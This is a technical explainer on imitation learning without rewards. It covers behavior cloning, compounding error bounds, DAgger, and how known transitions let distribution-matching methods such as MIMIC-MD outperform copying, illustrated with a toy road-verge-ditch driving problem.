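# Imitation learning with a simulator: matching the expert's state distribution when rewards are hidden

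## What does the learner have, and what is hidden from it?

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the learner, learns a task from recordings of an expert performing it. In reinforcement learning, the most closely related field, the program tries actions, receives a reward (a number that scores each step) and adjusts its behavior to collect more. An imitation learner sees which action the expert took in each situation but never sees the reward, and it should end up doing about as well as the expert by that hidden reward. The field is also called learning from demonstration or apprenticeship learning. Engineers use it for robot arms, self-driving cars, and small language models that reproduce the outputs of larger ones. The goal is generally to match the expert, not to beat it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (2025), a survey, lists this as a common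 source of confusion.

The simplest way to imitate an expert is to copy the recorded actions. Another approach also uses a simulator, or an exact description of how the world responds to actions, to search for behavior that leads to the same situations as the expert's. The benefit of the simulator depends on what the recordings leave out.

### Why the reward is missing

Most adults can show someone how to drive, but very few could write a formula that scores driving. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, list some of what a highway driver trades off: following distance, distance from the curb and from pedestrians, speed, perhaps a slight preference for the middle lane, and not changing lanes too often. A reward needs a weight for each of these. Abbeel and Ng could both drive competently, but they did not believe they could state the weights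 with confidence. They write that in practice, engineers adjust the reward by hand until the behavior looks right. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, say more generally that desired behavior is usually easy to describe in words but hard to capture in a hand-written reward.

Reviews of published driving rewards support this. In *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021) reviewed 19 papers that applied reinforcement learning to driving and devised eight sanity checks for the rewards. Most of the rewards failed the tests in the first three checks, and on some tests all of them did. Thirteen of the papers rewarded habits, such as staying near the center of the lane or not changing lanes, instead of outcomes. A penalty on lane changes discourages a car from moving over to give an erratic pedestrian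 more room. A designer who avoids such mistakes still has to weigh fuel, wear, passenger comfort and the interests of everyone else on the street, and the weights may differ from one region to the next. *A Review of Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) found no comprehensive framework for validating a driving reward, only a manual approach based on eight sanity checks.

Driving may be an unusually bad case. There is less reason to use imitation where success is easy to score, as with a win in a board game. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, suggest that reinforcement learning may be the better choice when a good simulator makes experience easy to gather. That advice assumes there is a reward, though, and even an excellent simulator does not come with one. Physics is enough to compute where a car will be after a turn of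 the wheel, but not to judge whether the turn was good driving.

### The problem in symbols

In a toy problem, a car starts on Road and drives for 100 steps. At each step it is on Road, on Verge or in Ditch.

The *state* $s$ is everything about the present situation that affects what happens next; for the car, it is one of the three places. The *action* $a$ is the driver's choice at that step, either to drive straight or to steer toward the road. A *policy* $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi_h(a \mid s)$ of taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$, and $\pi_E$ is the expert's policy. The *horizon* $H$ is the number of steps in one run, here $H = 100$. The *transition operator* $P$ gives the probability $P_h(s' \mid s, a)$ that taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$ leads to state $s'$.

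Under $P$, a car on Road stays there with probability 0.999 and slips to Verge with probability 0.001, whichever action the driver takes. On Verge, steering returns it to Road at the next step, and driving straight puts it in Ditch, which it can never leave.

The *reward* $r_h(s,a)$ is a number between 0 and 1 received for taking action $a$ in state $s$ at step $h$. The car earns 1 for each step on Road and 0 anywhere else, but the learner never sees the rewards. The expert drives straight on Road and always steers back from Verge. Its expected total reward over a run, written $J(\pi_E)$, is about 99.9.

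The *value function* $V_h^\pi(s)$ is the expected total reward from following policy $\pi$ from state $s$ at step $h$ to the end of the run. $Q_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the same quantity when the first action is $a$ and $\pi$ is followed afterwards. If the expert is on Verge with 50 steps left, counting the present one, its $Q$ value is about 49 for steering and 0 for driving straight.

The *occupancy measure* $d_h^\pi(s,a)$ is the probability that a policy is in state $s$ and takes action $a$ at step $h$. Summed over the run, it gives the expected number of visits. The expert spends about 99.9 steps driving straight on Road, about 0.1 steps steering on Verge, and none in Ditch. Any policy's expected total reward follows directly from its occupancy measure:

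$$J(\pi) = \sum_{s,a} \sum_{h=1}^{H} r_h(s,a)\, d_h^\pi(s,a).$$

Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Of Moments and Matching*, call the quantity the learner wants to make small the *imitation gap*, $J(\pi_E) - J(\pi)$. It is the expert's expected total reward minus the learner's, under the true reward. (It can be negative, if the expert is imperfect and the learner happens to do better.) Writing both terms with the formula above gives

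$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) = \sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} \bigl( d_h^{\pi_E}(s,a) - d_h^{\pi}(s,a) \bigr)\, r_h(s,a).$$

The reward only multiplies each bracketed term. If the learner's occupancy measure equals the expert's, every bracket is zero, and so is the gap, whatever the reward is. A learner may therefore be able to do well even when the reward is hidden.

The notation relies on the assumptions that the recordings contain everything that matters about the state and that the learner can take the expert's actions. Neither assumption always holds. For example, Gammelli and colleagues point out that a robot may be unable to execute a human demonstrator's movements.

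### Four kinds of access

A *demonstration* is one recorded run of the expert, $(s_1, a_1, \dots, s_H, a_H)$, without rewards. The learner usually starts with $N$ demonstrations. Its other resources vary a good deal between tasks, and researchers use several names for each arrangement.

In the **demonstrations-only** setting, the learner receives recordings of the expert and cannot try anything out. Rajaraman and colleagues call this the no-interaction setting, and others call it offline imitation learning. Much of today's robotics starts in this setting. *Has GPT-6-Astra Achieved Embodied Intelligence?* (2026) describes learning a policy from demonstrations as the dominant paradigm for robot control. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026), a survey of robot policies built on vision-language models, reports that one such policy, π0, was trained on about 10,000 hours of data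 from people operating robots by remote control. Supervised training on further recordings is the default way to adapt such a model to a particular robot. Real robots could in principle practice, but free exploration is expensive and sometimes dangerous. The same setting applies to language models when a small model trains on a fixed file of a larger model's answers.

**Demonstrations plus exact transitions.** In the *known-transition setting*, the learner also has the transition probabilities $P$ and the distribution of starting states. It can then calculate how often any policy would visit any state without running the policy. Games and puzzles with written rules fit this setting, as do artificial test problems such as the 128-by-128 grid on which Abbeel and Ng tried their method, where each move had a 30% chance of failing and becoming a random one. Rajaraman and colleagues connect the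 setting to robotics, where engineers often have accurate models of the machine but no good summary of the expert's rewards. Even accurate models of machines with tires or fingers are not exact, so for physical tasks the known-transition setting is best treated as an idealized limit on what a simulator could provide.

A learner with demonstrations and *simulator access* can try actions and watch the next states, but it sees no rewards. *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation* (2022) calls this online imitation learning. Li, Zhou and Zhang (2025) use the same setting in *Near-Optimal Second-Order Guarantees for Model-Based Adversarial Imitation Learning*, and count the $N$ demonstrations separately from the $K$ simulated runs. A current example is the BEHAVIOR challenge, a contest in which programs carry out household chores in simulation. *One Policy for 100 Household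 Tasks* (2026) describes an entry to it. Where no simulator exists, a team can train one. *XPACE* (2026) replaces the simulator with a learned world model, a network that predicts what follows from a robot's motions.

Sampling from a simulator is weaker than knowing $P$, because rare events take many runs to show up. In the car problem, a learner with $P$ can read off what happens on Verge, while a learner with a simulator reaches Verge in only about one run in eleven.

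**Some learners can question the expert during training.** The learner runs its own policy and asks what the expert would have done in the states it reached. The standard method, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), pairs those states with the expert's actions, adds the pairs to the old data and retrains the learner on the enlarged set. *GN0* (2026), a project on navigation from spoken-style instructions and camera images, used 284,000 samples of this kind. In a looser version, people step in while a robot works. Kadam and Parsa describe a system that folds laundry, makes espresso and assembles boxes. Its training data mixed demonstrations, the robot's own attempts and these expert interventions. Answering the learner's questions takes human time unless the expert is a program. People training a small language model to imitate a larger one can query the larger model as often as they can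 pay to run it.

A learner that knows the transitions $P$ exactly has all the information a simulator could provide, and a simulator provides information that demonstrations alone do not. Querying the expert provides information about the expert's policy $\pi_E$ rather than about $P$. Papers do not always distinguish these two kinds of access, and "interaction" can mean either acting in the environment or querying the expert. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) distinguish them clearly: in inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from the demonstrations, the learner may know the dynamics or act in the environment, but it never queries the expert. Most methods that match the expert's occupancy measure have the same restriction.

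### Behavior cloning, the baseline

Any method that uses a simulator has to justify itself against *behavior cloning*, which needs only the demonstrations. The procedure is ordinary supervised learning. Split the recordings into pairs of state and action, up to $N \times H$ of them. Choose a form for the policy, say a neural network. Choose a loss that measures how far its predictions are from the expert's actions, and adjust the policy until the loss on the recorded pairs is small. A common choice is the log loss,

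$$\hat{\pi} = \arg\min_{\pi} \; - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{h=1}^{H} \log \pi_h\bigl(a_h^i \mid s_h^i\bigr),$$

where $(s_h^i, a_h^i)$ is the pair at step $h$ of demonstration $i$. The learner never acts while it trains.

When the states are few enough to list in a table, the learner copies the expert's action in every state that appears in the data at a given step. If the expert's action varied, the learner copies the observed frequencies. In states that do not appear, the loss does not depend on the policy's action, so the action must be chosen some other way. Rajaraman and colleagues allow any action when the expert is deterministic. The "mimic the expert" baseline of Abbeel and Ng picks at random. A neural network extrapolates from the states it has seen, which can work very well or very badly.

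### Five recordings of a careful driver

The learner receives five demonstrations of the car, each with 99 transitions between steps. The chance that none of them contains a slip is $0.999^{495}$, or about 0.6, so the data probably consist of 500 identical pairs of the state Road and the action "drive straight".

Two policies fit these data perfectly. One drives straight on Road and steers back from Verge, as the expert does. The other drives straight everywhere. The data give no basis for choosing between them by behavior cloning, and a network trained on only one action will probably drive straight on Verge too. The car then goes into Ditch and gets no reward for the rest of the run, so one wrong action loses far more than one step's reward. Choosing at random on Verge puts the car in Ditch half the time.

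More demonstrations would help, but slowly. It takes 31 to bring the chance that none of them includes Verge below 5%, and a real road has many kinds of verge, most of them rarer than this one. A good expert seldom gets into trouble, which makes such states even scarcer in the data. *XPACE* notes that robot demonstrations also mostly show success, so they contain little about how to recover.

Suppose the learner also has the transition operator. It can then predict exactly that steering on Verge leads to Road and driving straight leads to Ditch. It still has to choose between them without a reward that ranks Road above Ditch or a recording of what the expert does on Verge.

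## Why do mistakes compound when the learner only copies?

In the car problem, a learner that drives straight everywhere disagrees with the expert only on Verge, where the expert spends about 0.1 of its 100 steps, so the learner's error rate on the expert's states is 0.1%. The imitation gap is still about 4.7 steps' worth of reward per run, because the error puts the car in Ditch until the run ends. If a run is ten times longer, at 1,000 steps, the error rate stays at 0.1% but the gap grows nearly eightyfold, to about 367 steps' worth of reward.

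### Counting the steps after the first mistake

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, put a general limit on this growth. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance, averaged over the steps of a run, that the learner picks a different action from a deterministic expert's in a state that the expert visits. If chance events fall out the same way for both, learner and expert pass through the same states until they first disagree. The chance that they disagree somewhere in the run is at most $\varepsilon H$, the sum of the chances at each step. After that the learner can lose at most the reward of the remaining steps, which is no more than $H$. Multiplying the two gives

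$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \varepsilon H^2.$$

Rajaraman and colleagues work through a simple case in which the learner errs with probability $\varepsilon$ at every step and never recovers. The first mistake comes at step $t$ with probability $\varepsilon(1-\varepsilon)^{t-1}$ and costs $H-t+1$ steps, so the expected loss is

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H} \varepsilon (1-\varepsilon)^{t-1} (H-t+1).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $H = 100$, this comes to about 37 steps. A learner that recovered immediately after each mistake would lose only the steps on which it erred, about 1 in total. Doubling the horizon to $H = 200$ raises these losses to about 114 and 2 steps. When $\varepsilon H$ is small, the sum is close to $\varepsilon H^2/2$, half the bound. *Compounding error* means that the loss grows faster than in proportion to the horizon.

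Training does not reveal the problem, because supervised learning measures $\varepsilon$ on the expert's states, while the mistakes compound in other states. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) cites an example in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the one before. The program errs 1% of the time when it receives the correct previous item, but can err about 29% of the time when it has to use its own previous prediction.

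### States missing from the recordings

The bound takes $\varepsilon$ as given. Rajaraman and colleagues worked out how large $\varepsilon$ is after $N$ demonstrations when the number of states $|S|$ is small, the expert is deterministic, and the policy can choose different actions in the same state at different steps. Behavior cloning copies the expert wherever it has data, so it can err only in states that no demonstration visits at that step.

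Suppose the expert is in a certain state at step $h$ with probability $p$. All $N$ demonstrations miss it with probability $(1-p)^N$, so on average it adds at most $p(1-p)^N$ to the error rate at that step. That is small for common states, which the recordings almost always include, and also for very rare ones, which hardly ever come up. The worst case is a state that turns up about once in $N$ runs, and even that state adds less than $0.37/N$. Summed over all the states, the error rate is of order $|S|/N$. Ross and Bagnell's bound then gives behavior cloning an imitation gap of order

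$$\frac{|S|H^2}{N}.$$

To keep the gap fixed when the horizon doubles, the learner needs four times as many demonstrations.

No method can improve on this in the worst case without some information about the transitions. Rajaraman and colleagues proved this with problems in which the expert's action leads to a state drawn at random from a fixed distribution, and any other action leads to a state with no reward and no exit. Most states have probability $1/(N+1)$, which maximizes the harm from states missing from the demonstrations. A learner that reaches a missing state has no data on what the expert would do there or where any action leads, so it has to guess, and a wrong guess means no reward for the rest of the run. For every method, there is a problem of this kind on which the gap is at least of order $|S|H^2/N$, up to the maximum possible loss of $H$.

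Even questioning the expert does not help in these problems. A learner that deviates from the expert's action lands in the dead end, where it can learn nothing more about the expert's choices. It learns most by following the expert's answers for the whole run, and $N$ such runs contain the same information as $N$ demonstrations.

The new lower bound is a stronger result than the earlier one. Ross and Bagnell gave an example of a policy that errs at rate $\varepsilon$ and loses on the order of $\varepsilon H^2$, but Rajaraman and colleagues point out that behavior cloning would match the expert exactly on that example after a single demonstration. The new bound does not apply to learners that know the transition operator, and MIMIC-MD, which Rajaraman and colleagues designed for that setting, achieves a loss below it.

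### Cheap mistakes and fatal ones

Many tasks are more forgiving than the dead-end problems. *Recoverability*, written $\mu$, measures how forgiving a task is. It is the most reward the expert itself would lose by taking one wrong action and then continuing as usual:

$$\mu = \max_{h,s,a} \left[ Q_h^{\pi_E}(s, \pi_E(s)) - Q_h^{\pi_E}(s,a) \right].$$

A small $\mu$ means the expert can recover from any mistake. In the car problem, $\mu$ is about 98 because driving straight on Verge at step 2 loses nearly the whole run. If a tow truck returned the car from Ditch to Road at the next step, $\mu$ would be about 1.

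Swamy and colleagues use two small examples to show the difference. In LOOP, the aim is to spend time in one good state. A wrong action can take the learner to a state absent from the demonstrations, but the expert would step back from it, so $\mu = 1$. In CLIFF, one wrong action drops the learner into a state it can never leave, and $\mu$ is as large as the horizon. More generally, $\mu$ is small if the expert can recover from any mistake in a few steps.

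In CLIFF, a learner can also lose the full $\varepsilon H^2$, twice the loss in the simple case. Suppose the learner errs only in the starting state, where it steps off the edge with probability $\varepsilon H$. Its error rate averaged over the run is $\varepsilon$, but it loses all $H$ steps with probability $\varepsilon H$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, the learner goes over the edge immediately in one run in ten, for an average loss of 10 steps per run.

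Recoverability describes what the expert could do, and the learner can't always do the same. In LOOP, the expert recovers easily, but a learner trained by behavior cloning has no recorded expert action for the unfamiliar state and may choose wrongly there at every remaining step.

DAgger supplies that answer by having the learner ask the expert about the states the learner reaches. Ross and colleagues' analysis compares runs in which the expert takes over from the learner at different steps. Delaying the takeover by one step gives the learner one more action, in a state it reached by itself. A wrong action there loses at most $\mu$, because the expert handles everything afterward. Summing over the steps gives a gap of at most $\mu \varepsilon H$, where $\varepsilon$ is now the error rate on the learner's own states. At a 1% error rate over 100 steps, this bound is 1 step in LOOP, but in CLIFF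 it is no better than the old bound.

The result can also be stated in terms of data. Let $\Pi$ be the set of policies the learner chooses from. Its logarithm, $\log|\Pi|$, measures roughly how much information it takes to single one out. After $N$ runs with the expert's answers, DAgger's gap is of order

$$\frac{\mu H \log|\Pi|}{N}.$$

When $\mu$ is a small constant, this grows only linearly with the horizon, which for years was the main theoretical argument for querying the expert. Ross and colleagues also found that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering in the racing game Super Tux Kart and at playing Super Mario Bros.

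### Does behavior cloning really need so much data?

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, challenged that argument. They found that behavior cloning with the log loss can also have a gap that grows only linearly with the horizon, without any questions to the expert. Their result assumes a deterministic expert whose policy is among the candidates in $\Pi$. If the total reward of a run is at most $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

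$$J(\pi_E) - J(\pi) \le \frac{8R \log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}.$$

The horizon enters this bound only through $R$ and $\Pi$. The reason is easier to see with whole runs than with single steps. Suppose a candidate policy disagrees with the expert somewhere in 5% of the expert's runs. The chance that 100 demonstrations include none of those runs is $0.95^{100}$, about 0.6%, whether a run has ten steps or ten thousand. With many candidates, a few bad ones may match every demonstration by luck, and the $\log|\Pi|$ term accounts for this. A candidate that matches all $N$ demonstrations disagrees with the expert in a share of runs of order $\log|\Pi|/N$, and it loses at most $R$ on each of those runs.

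The older analysis used the same quantity, $\log|\Pi|/N$, as a limit on the error rate per step, and then multiplied by $H$ to cover the run. Under Foster and colleagues' assumptions, that multiplication is unnecessary because the demonstrations already limit errors over the whole run. Counting wrong actions gives the same rate as the log loss if all the candidates are deterministic and training drives the count to zero. If training stops short of that, the leftover error can hurt the learner's performance $H$ times as much as it does with the log loss.

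This is consistent with the result of Rajaraman and colleagues, who allowed the expert a different policy at each step. In the car problem, a learner that uses one policy throughout needs to see the expert on Verge only once, at any step, and has a 95% chance of doing so with 31 demonstrations. A learner that treats each step separately has to see Verge at step 2, again at step 3, and so on, and needs about 3,000 demonstrations for a 95% chance of seeing it at any given step. With separate policies, each additional step adds states that the demonstrations may not cover, so the chance of a disagreement somewhere in the run grows with $H$. The loss after a disagreement also grows with $H$, so the expected loss grows with $H^2$. Sharing one policy across steps removes the first factor of $H$, and fixing the total reward removes the second.

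The table gives the order of behavior cloning's gap in each case for a deterministic expert, where $\Pi_1$ is the set of candidates at a single step.

| | One policy shared across steps | A separate policy at each step |
|---|---|---|
| Total reward at most 1 | $\log\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ | $H \log\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / N$ |
| Reward up to 1 per step | $H \log\lvert\Pi\rvert / N$ | $H^2 \log\lvert\Pi_1\rvert / N$ |

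Most applied work is in the first column, since a neural network normally uses the same weights at every step. There, DAgger's bound of order $\mu H \log|\Pi|/N$ is no improvement unless $\mu$ is well below 1. Foster and colleagues also proved that no method can do better than order $H/N$ on every such problem when each step's reward can reach 1. Their proof uses only two states, two actions and two candidate policies, and the result holds even if the learner knows the transitions and can question an expert with $\mu = 1$. In the second column, questioning the expert helps because it replaces one factor of $H$ with $\mu$.

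The linear growth in the number of demonstrations needed depends partly on the expert being deterministic. If the expert acts partly at random and each step's reward can reach 1, the gap can be of order $H\sqrt{\log|\Pi|/N}$, and that number grows with $H^2$. No method avoids this in general, even if the learner can ask the expert questions. The growth is linear again if no single action can change the expected reward by much.

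The other assumption is *realizability*, meaning that the expert's policy is one of the candidates. When it isn't, the problem is called *misspecification*. If even the best candidate has an error rate of $\varepsilon$ per step, a learner that minimizes the number of wrong actions can lose on the order of $RH\varepsilon$, which is $\varepsilon H^2$ again when $R = H$. The log loss avoids the extra factor only if some candidate is close to the expert over whole runs, which is a stricter condition. I doubt that any network exactly reproduces a human driver, so this assumption seems to me the more serious limitation for robots and cars.

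Foster and colleagues show that asking the expert questions can still help. They describe a two-step problem in which the expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern and its second action is a simple correction. DAgger can learn the correction from a handful of runs and ignore the pattern, which behavior cloning has to learn. This advantage does not come from the length of the horizon, since the problem has only two steps.

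Foster and colleagues tested the effect of the horizon on two standard tasks, varying it from 50 to 500 steps. In Walker2d, a simulated stick figure walks by controlling its joints. In BeamRider, an Atari game, the player shoots down enemies. The experts were networks trained by reinforcement learning. The learners were networks of the same design with fresh random weights, so they could represent the experts' policies, as realizability requires. For a given number of demonstrations, the reward gap between expert and learner in Walker2d was about the same at every horizon, and in BeamRider it shrank slightly as runs got longer. Foster and colleagues suggest that this is because longer demonstrations contain more data. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's total reward averaged 1 at every horizon, so a constant gap corresponds to linear growth in a task that gives a fixed reward per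 step.

In two other tasks, the gap grew with the horizon. The growth was slight in Car, a game of dodging obstacles, and clear in Dyck, where a small language model has to close a series of brackets in the right order. Longer bracket sequences are harder to complete, and the size of the expert network's weights rose with the horizon, which suggests the learner had a more complicated policy to copy. The experiments support the theory where its assumptions hold, but they do not test what happens when the learner cannot represent the expert.

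### Steering angles and joint torques

These bounds depend on the learner reproducing the expert's actions exactly most of the time. That is reasonable for moves in a game or words in a sentence, but not for a steering angle. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple example. From $n$ noiseless samples, a learner can estimate a function of limited slope to within about $1/n$, but its estimate will essentially never equal the true value. If every mismatch counts as an error, the error rate is 100% and $\varepsilon H^2$ is useless. The outcome depends instead on whether later steps shrink a small error or magnify it.

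Simchowitz and colleagues proved that copying errors can grow exponentially with the number of steps, $H$, even in a system where any disturbance dies away quickly, both under the expert's control and with no control. In such a system, the gap between the learner's performance and the expert's can be at least on the order of $1.05^H$ times the error achievable on the expert's states, up to a fixed ceiling. Over 100 steps, that is a factor of about 130. This result covers every method that uses only demonstrations and produces a smooth policy based on the current state, with either no randomness or the same randomness in every state. If the system may be unstable without the expert's control, the factor is $2^H$, or about a million after 20 steps, for every method that uses only demonstrations.

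The same paper illustrates this with a one-dimensional example. Let $x$ be the learner's distance from its proper course. Each step multiplies $x$ by either 1.05 or −1.05 and then adds the learner's correction. The learner does not know which sign applies, and an expert that stays on course never reveals it. If the correction is $kx$, the multiplier becomes $1.05+k$ or $-1.05+k$, and for any $k$, at least one of these has an absolute value of at least 1.05. A policy with memory could observe one step, work out the sign and correct for it. In the stable systems of the first result, doing nothing would be safe, but it would not match the expert's recorded actions.

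When Simchowitz and colleagues trained policies on one of these stable systems, behavior cloning's errors in execution rose during training even as its error on held-out demonstrations fell, and it did worse than random actions. Diffusion Policy, which generates actions by a process like the one image generators use, did better than ordinary behavior cloning, and its errors no longer grew exponentially when it committed to several actions at a time.

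Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) explain why this last technique, called action chunking, works in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning*. In a system that is stable when left alone, errors can compound because of the learner's own badly tuned reactions to each new state. Executing several actions without checking the state in between gives disturbances time to die away. For systems that need active control, they propose adding random noise to the expert's actions during recording, so that the demonstrations show how the expert responds to small disturbances. They prove that this prevents errors from growing exponentially, without repeatedly questioning the expert. On HalfCheetah, a simulated running task, adding enough noise worked about as well as methods that do question the expert repeatedly. Adding noise requires control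 over how the demonstrations are made, which a learner with a fixed set of recordings does not have.

The results on exponential error growth concern specially constructed systems, and not every continuous task behaves this way. Foster and colleagues saw no such growth in runs of up to 500 steps on Walker2d, which also has continuous actions. Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behavior cloning avoids the problem when the expert keeps the system stable and visits varied enough states.

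Their lower bounds also assume that the learner does not know how the system responds to its actions. If it did know, and the expert were guaranteed to keep the system stable, the learner could rule out every policy that lets small errors grow and choose among the rest, although the search might be slow. Inverse reinforcement learning from the recordings alone does not provide this protection.

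## How does knowing the transitions help the learner return to the expert's states?

After five demonstrations that show only Road, a behavior cloning learner that chooses at random on Verge collects about 2.4 steps' worth of reward less per run than the expert. A learner that also has the transition operator $P$ can work out how many of the 100 steps each policy would spend in each place, without driving at all:

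| | Road | Verge | Ditch |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five recordings | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Steer on Verge | 99.9 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Choose at random on Verge | 97.5 | 0.1 | 2.4 |
| Drive straight on Verge | 95.2 | 0.1 | 4.7 |

All three policies drive straight on Road, as the expert does in the recordings. Only the policy that steers on Verge reproduces the recorded state distribution almost exactly. The other two spend time in Ditch, which never appears in the recordings. A learner that picks the policy whose state distribution is closest to the recorded one will therefore steer on Verge, although nobody has shown it what to do there or told it that Ditch is bad.

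The learner can choose to steer without knowing that Ditch is bad. Each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, so spending one step fewer on Road lowers the total reward by at most 1. Compared with the recorded runs, steering can lose at most 0.1 reward, whatever the reward is, while driving straight can lose up to 4.8. The learner needs only one demonstration to make this choice, whereas cloning needed 31 for a 95% chance of seeing Verge at all.

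The rule is cautious. If driving straight from Verge led to a harmless shortcut instead of Ditch, the learner would avoid the shortcut too, because the expert never took it.

Knowing the transitions also solves the one-dimensional steering example from Simchowitz and colleagues. A learner that knows whether the multiplier is 1.05 or −1.05 can apply exactly the opposite correction.

### Matching the recordings too closely

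The car problem is easy for this method because any recording gives a good estimate of where the expert spends its time. In general, the recordings are a random sample, and a learner can match that sample too closely.

Let $\hat d_h(s,a)$ be the share of the $N$ demonstrations that are in state $s$ and take action $a$ at step $h$. The simplest form of *distribution matching*, called raw matching below, chooses the policy that minimizes

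$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} \bigl| d_h^{\pi}(s,a) - \hat d_h(s,a) \bigr|.$$

The expert's policy is one of the candidates, so the chosen policy is at least as close to the recordings as the expert's policy is. Its distance from the expert is then at most twice the sampling error in the recordings. With a deterministic expert and $|S|$ states, that error is of order $\sqrt{|S|/N}$ at each step, and adding it up over the run gives an imitation gap of order

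$$H\sqrt{\frac{|S|}{N}}.$$

This gap grows only linearly with the horizon, so errors do not compound. But halving it takes four times as many demonstrations, while cloning needs only twice as many.

Rajaraman and colleagues suspected in 2020 that raw matching could not do much better, because it doesn't use the fact that the expert's action is known in every state the data cover. Swamy, Rajaraman and colleagues proved this in 2022, in *Minimax Optimal Online Imitation Learning via Replay Estimation*. Their proof uses a problem with two states, A and B, described next for 10,000 demonstrations of 100 steps each.

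A run starts in A with probability 0.99 and in B with probability 0.01. From A, every action leads to A or B with equal probability. From B, the expert's action also leads to A or B with equal probability, but another action keeps the run in B. From step 2 on, the run stays in the same state, and each step in A earns a reward of 1.

The expert's runs divide evenly between A and B, but the split in 10,000 recordings will typically be off by about half a percentage point. Suppose 50.5% of them end up in B. If the learner always stays when it starts in B, its share in B rises from 50% to exactly 50.5%. This makes the match worse for 1% of runs at the first step but better at the other 99 steps, so this policy scores better under raw matching. The data contain about 100 recordings that start in B, and in every one the expert chose the other action. The learner ignores all of these examples to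 match a sampling error and loses about half a step's reward per run, whereas cloning would almost certainly lose nothing.

### Copying where possible, matching elsewhere

Rajaraman and colleagues designed MIMIC-MD (the MD stands for "minimum distance") to keep the known actions and use the transitions for the rest. It assumes a deterministic expert and works in four steps:

1. Split the $N$ demonstrations at random into two halves.
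2. Copy the expert's action in every state that appears in the first half at that step. These states are *covered*.
3. In the second half, find the runs that enter an uncovered state. From that point to the end of the run, count how often they are in each state and take each action at each step.
4. Among all the policies that obey step 2, choose the one whose own uncovered runs come closest to those counts.

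Write $u_h^{\pi}(s,a)$ for the probability that a run of policy $\pi$ has entered an uncovered state by step $h$ and is in state $s$ taking action $a$ at step $h$. The learner can compute this from $P$. If $\hat u_h(s,a)$ is the corresponding share of runs in the second half, the last step minimizes

$$\sum_{h=1}^{H} \sum_{s,a} \bigl| u_h^{\pi}(s,a) - \hat u_h(s,a) \bigr|.$$

A run that leaves the covered states stays in the count even if it comes back. The learner needs fresh data for this count because the runs in the first half never leave the states they cover.

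Suppose there are 20 demonstrations of the car, ten in each half. In the first half, the car is always on Road. In the second half, one run slips onto Verge at step 40 and is back on Road from step 41 to step 100. The learner copies "drive straight" on Road. After a slip, it tries to match that one run, which is a tenth of the second half, so from step 41 it aims to have 10% of runs on Road after a slip and none in Ditch. By the end, a little over 9% of the learner's runs will have slipped at least once. These runs will be on Road if the learner steers on Verge, and in Ditch if it drives straight. The learner therefore steers, even at steps where no demonstration includes a slip.

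With the five clean recordings, though, MIMIC-MD gives steering and driving straight the same score, because every policy slips equally often and the second half contains no slip to match. Raw matching gets this case right. MIMIC-MD has the better worst-case guarantee, but it isn't better on every problem.

Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a model to data, would not settle the choice either. Rajaraman and colleagues point out that all policies that copy the recorded actions make the recordings equally likely. These policies differ only in states the recordings do not contain.

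### Where the smaller error comes from

The learner takes the same actions as the expert in covered states, so a run that never leaves them has the same probability and earns the same reward under both. The whole imitation gap therefore comes from runs that leave. Let $q$ be the probability that an expert's run leaves the covered states. As in the analysis of cloning, the expert is in an uncovered state at any one step with probability of order $|S|/N$, so over $H$ steps $q$ is at most of order $|S|H/N$.

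MIMIC-MD has to estimate where these runs go. If something happens with a small probability $p$, its share in $N$ runs is typically off by about $\sqrt{p/N}$. At a given step, the probabilities of the different states add up to at most $q$. The errors are largest when $q$ is spread evenly, with $p = q/|S|$ for each state, and they then add up to

$$|S| \sqrt{\frac{q}{|S|N}} = \sqrt{\frac{|S|\,q}{N}}.$$

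Putting in $q = |S|H/N$ gives $|S|\sqrt{H}/N$ per step. Over all $H$ steps, the gap is of order

$$\frac{|S|H^{3/2}}{N}.$$

The same formula gives the slower rate of raw matching. Raw matching has to estimate the distribution of all runs, so $q = 1$ and the error is $\sqrt{|S|/N}$ per step and $H\sqrt{|S|/N}$ per run. MIMIC-MD does better because the part it has to estimate shrinks as the data grow. When there are so few demonstrations that most runs leave the covered states, its guarantee is the same as that of raw matching.

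For a problem with $|S| = 10$ states and a horizon of $H = 100$, the three guarantees are as follows, with constants dropped:

| Demonstrations | Behavior cloning, $\lvert S\rvert H^2/N$ | Raw matching, $H\sqrt{\lvert S\rvert/N}$ | MIMIC-MD, $\lvert S\rvert H^{3/2}/N$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 10 | 3.2 | 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1 | 0.32 | 0.01 |

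Raw matching has a smaller guaranteed gap than cloning with fewer than 100,000 demonstrations, and a larger one with more. MIMIC-MD's guaranteed gap is smaller than cloning's by a factor of $\sqrt{H}$, here 10, for any number of demonstrations. Reducing the guaranteed gap to one step takes 100,000 demonstrations with cloning or raw matching, and 10,000 with MIMIC-MD.

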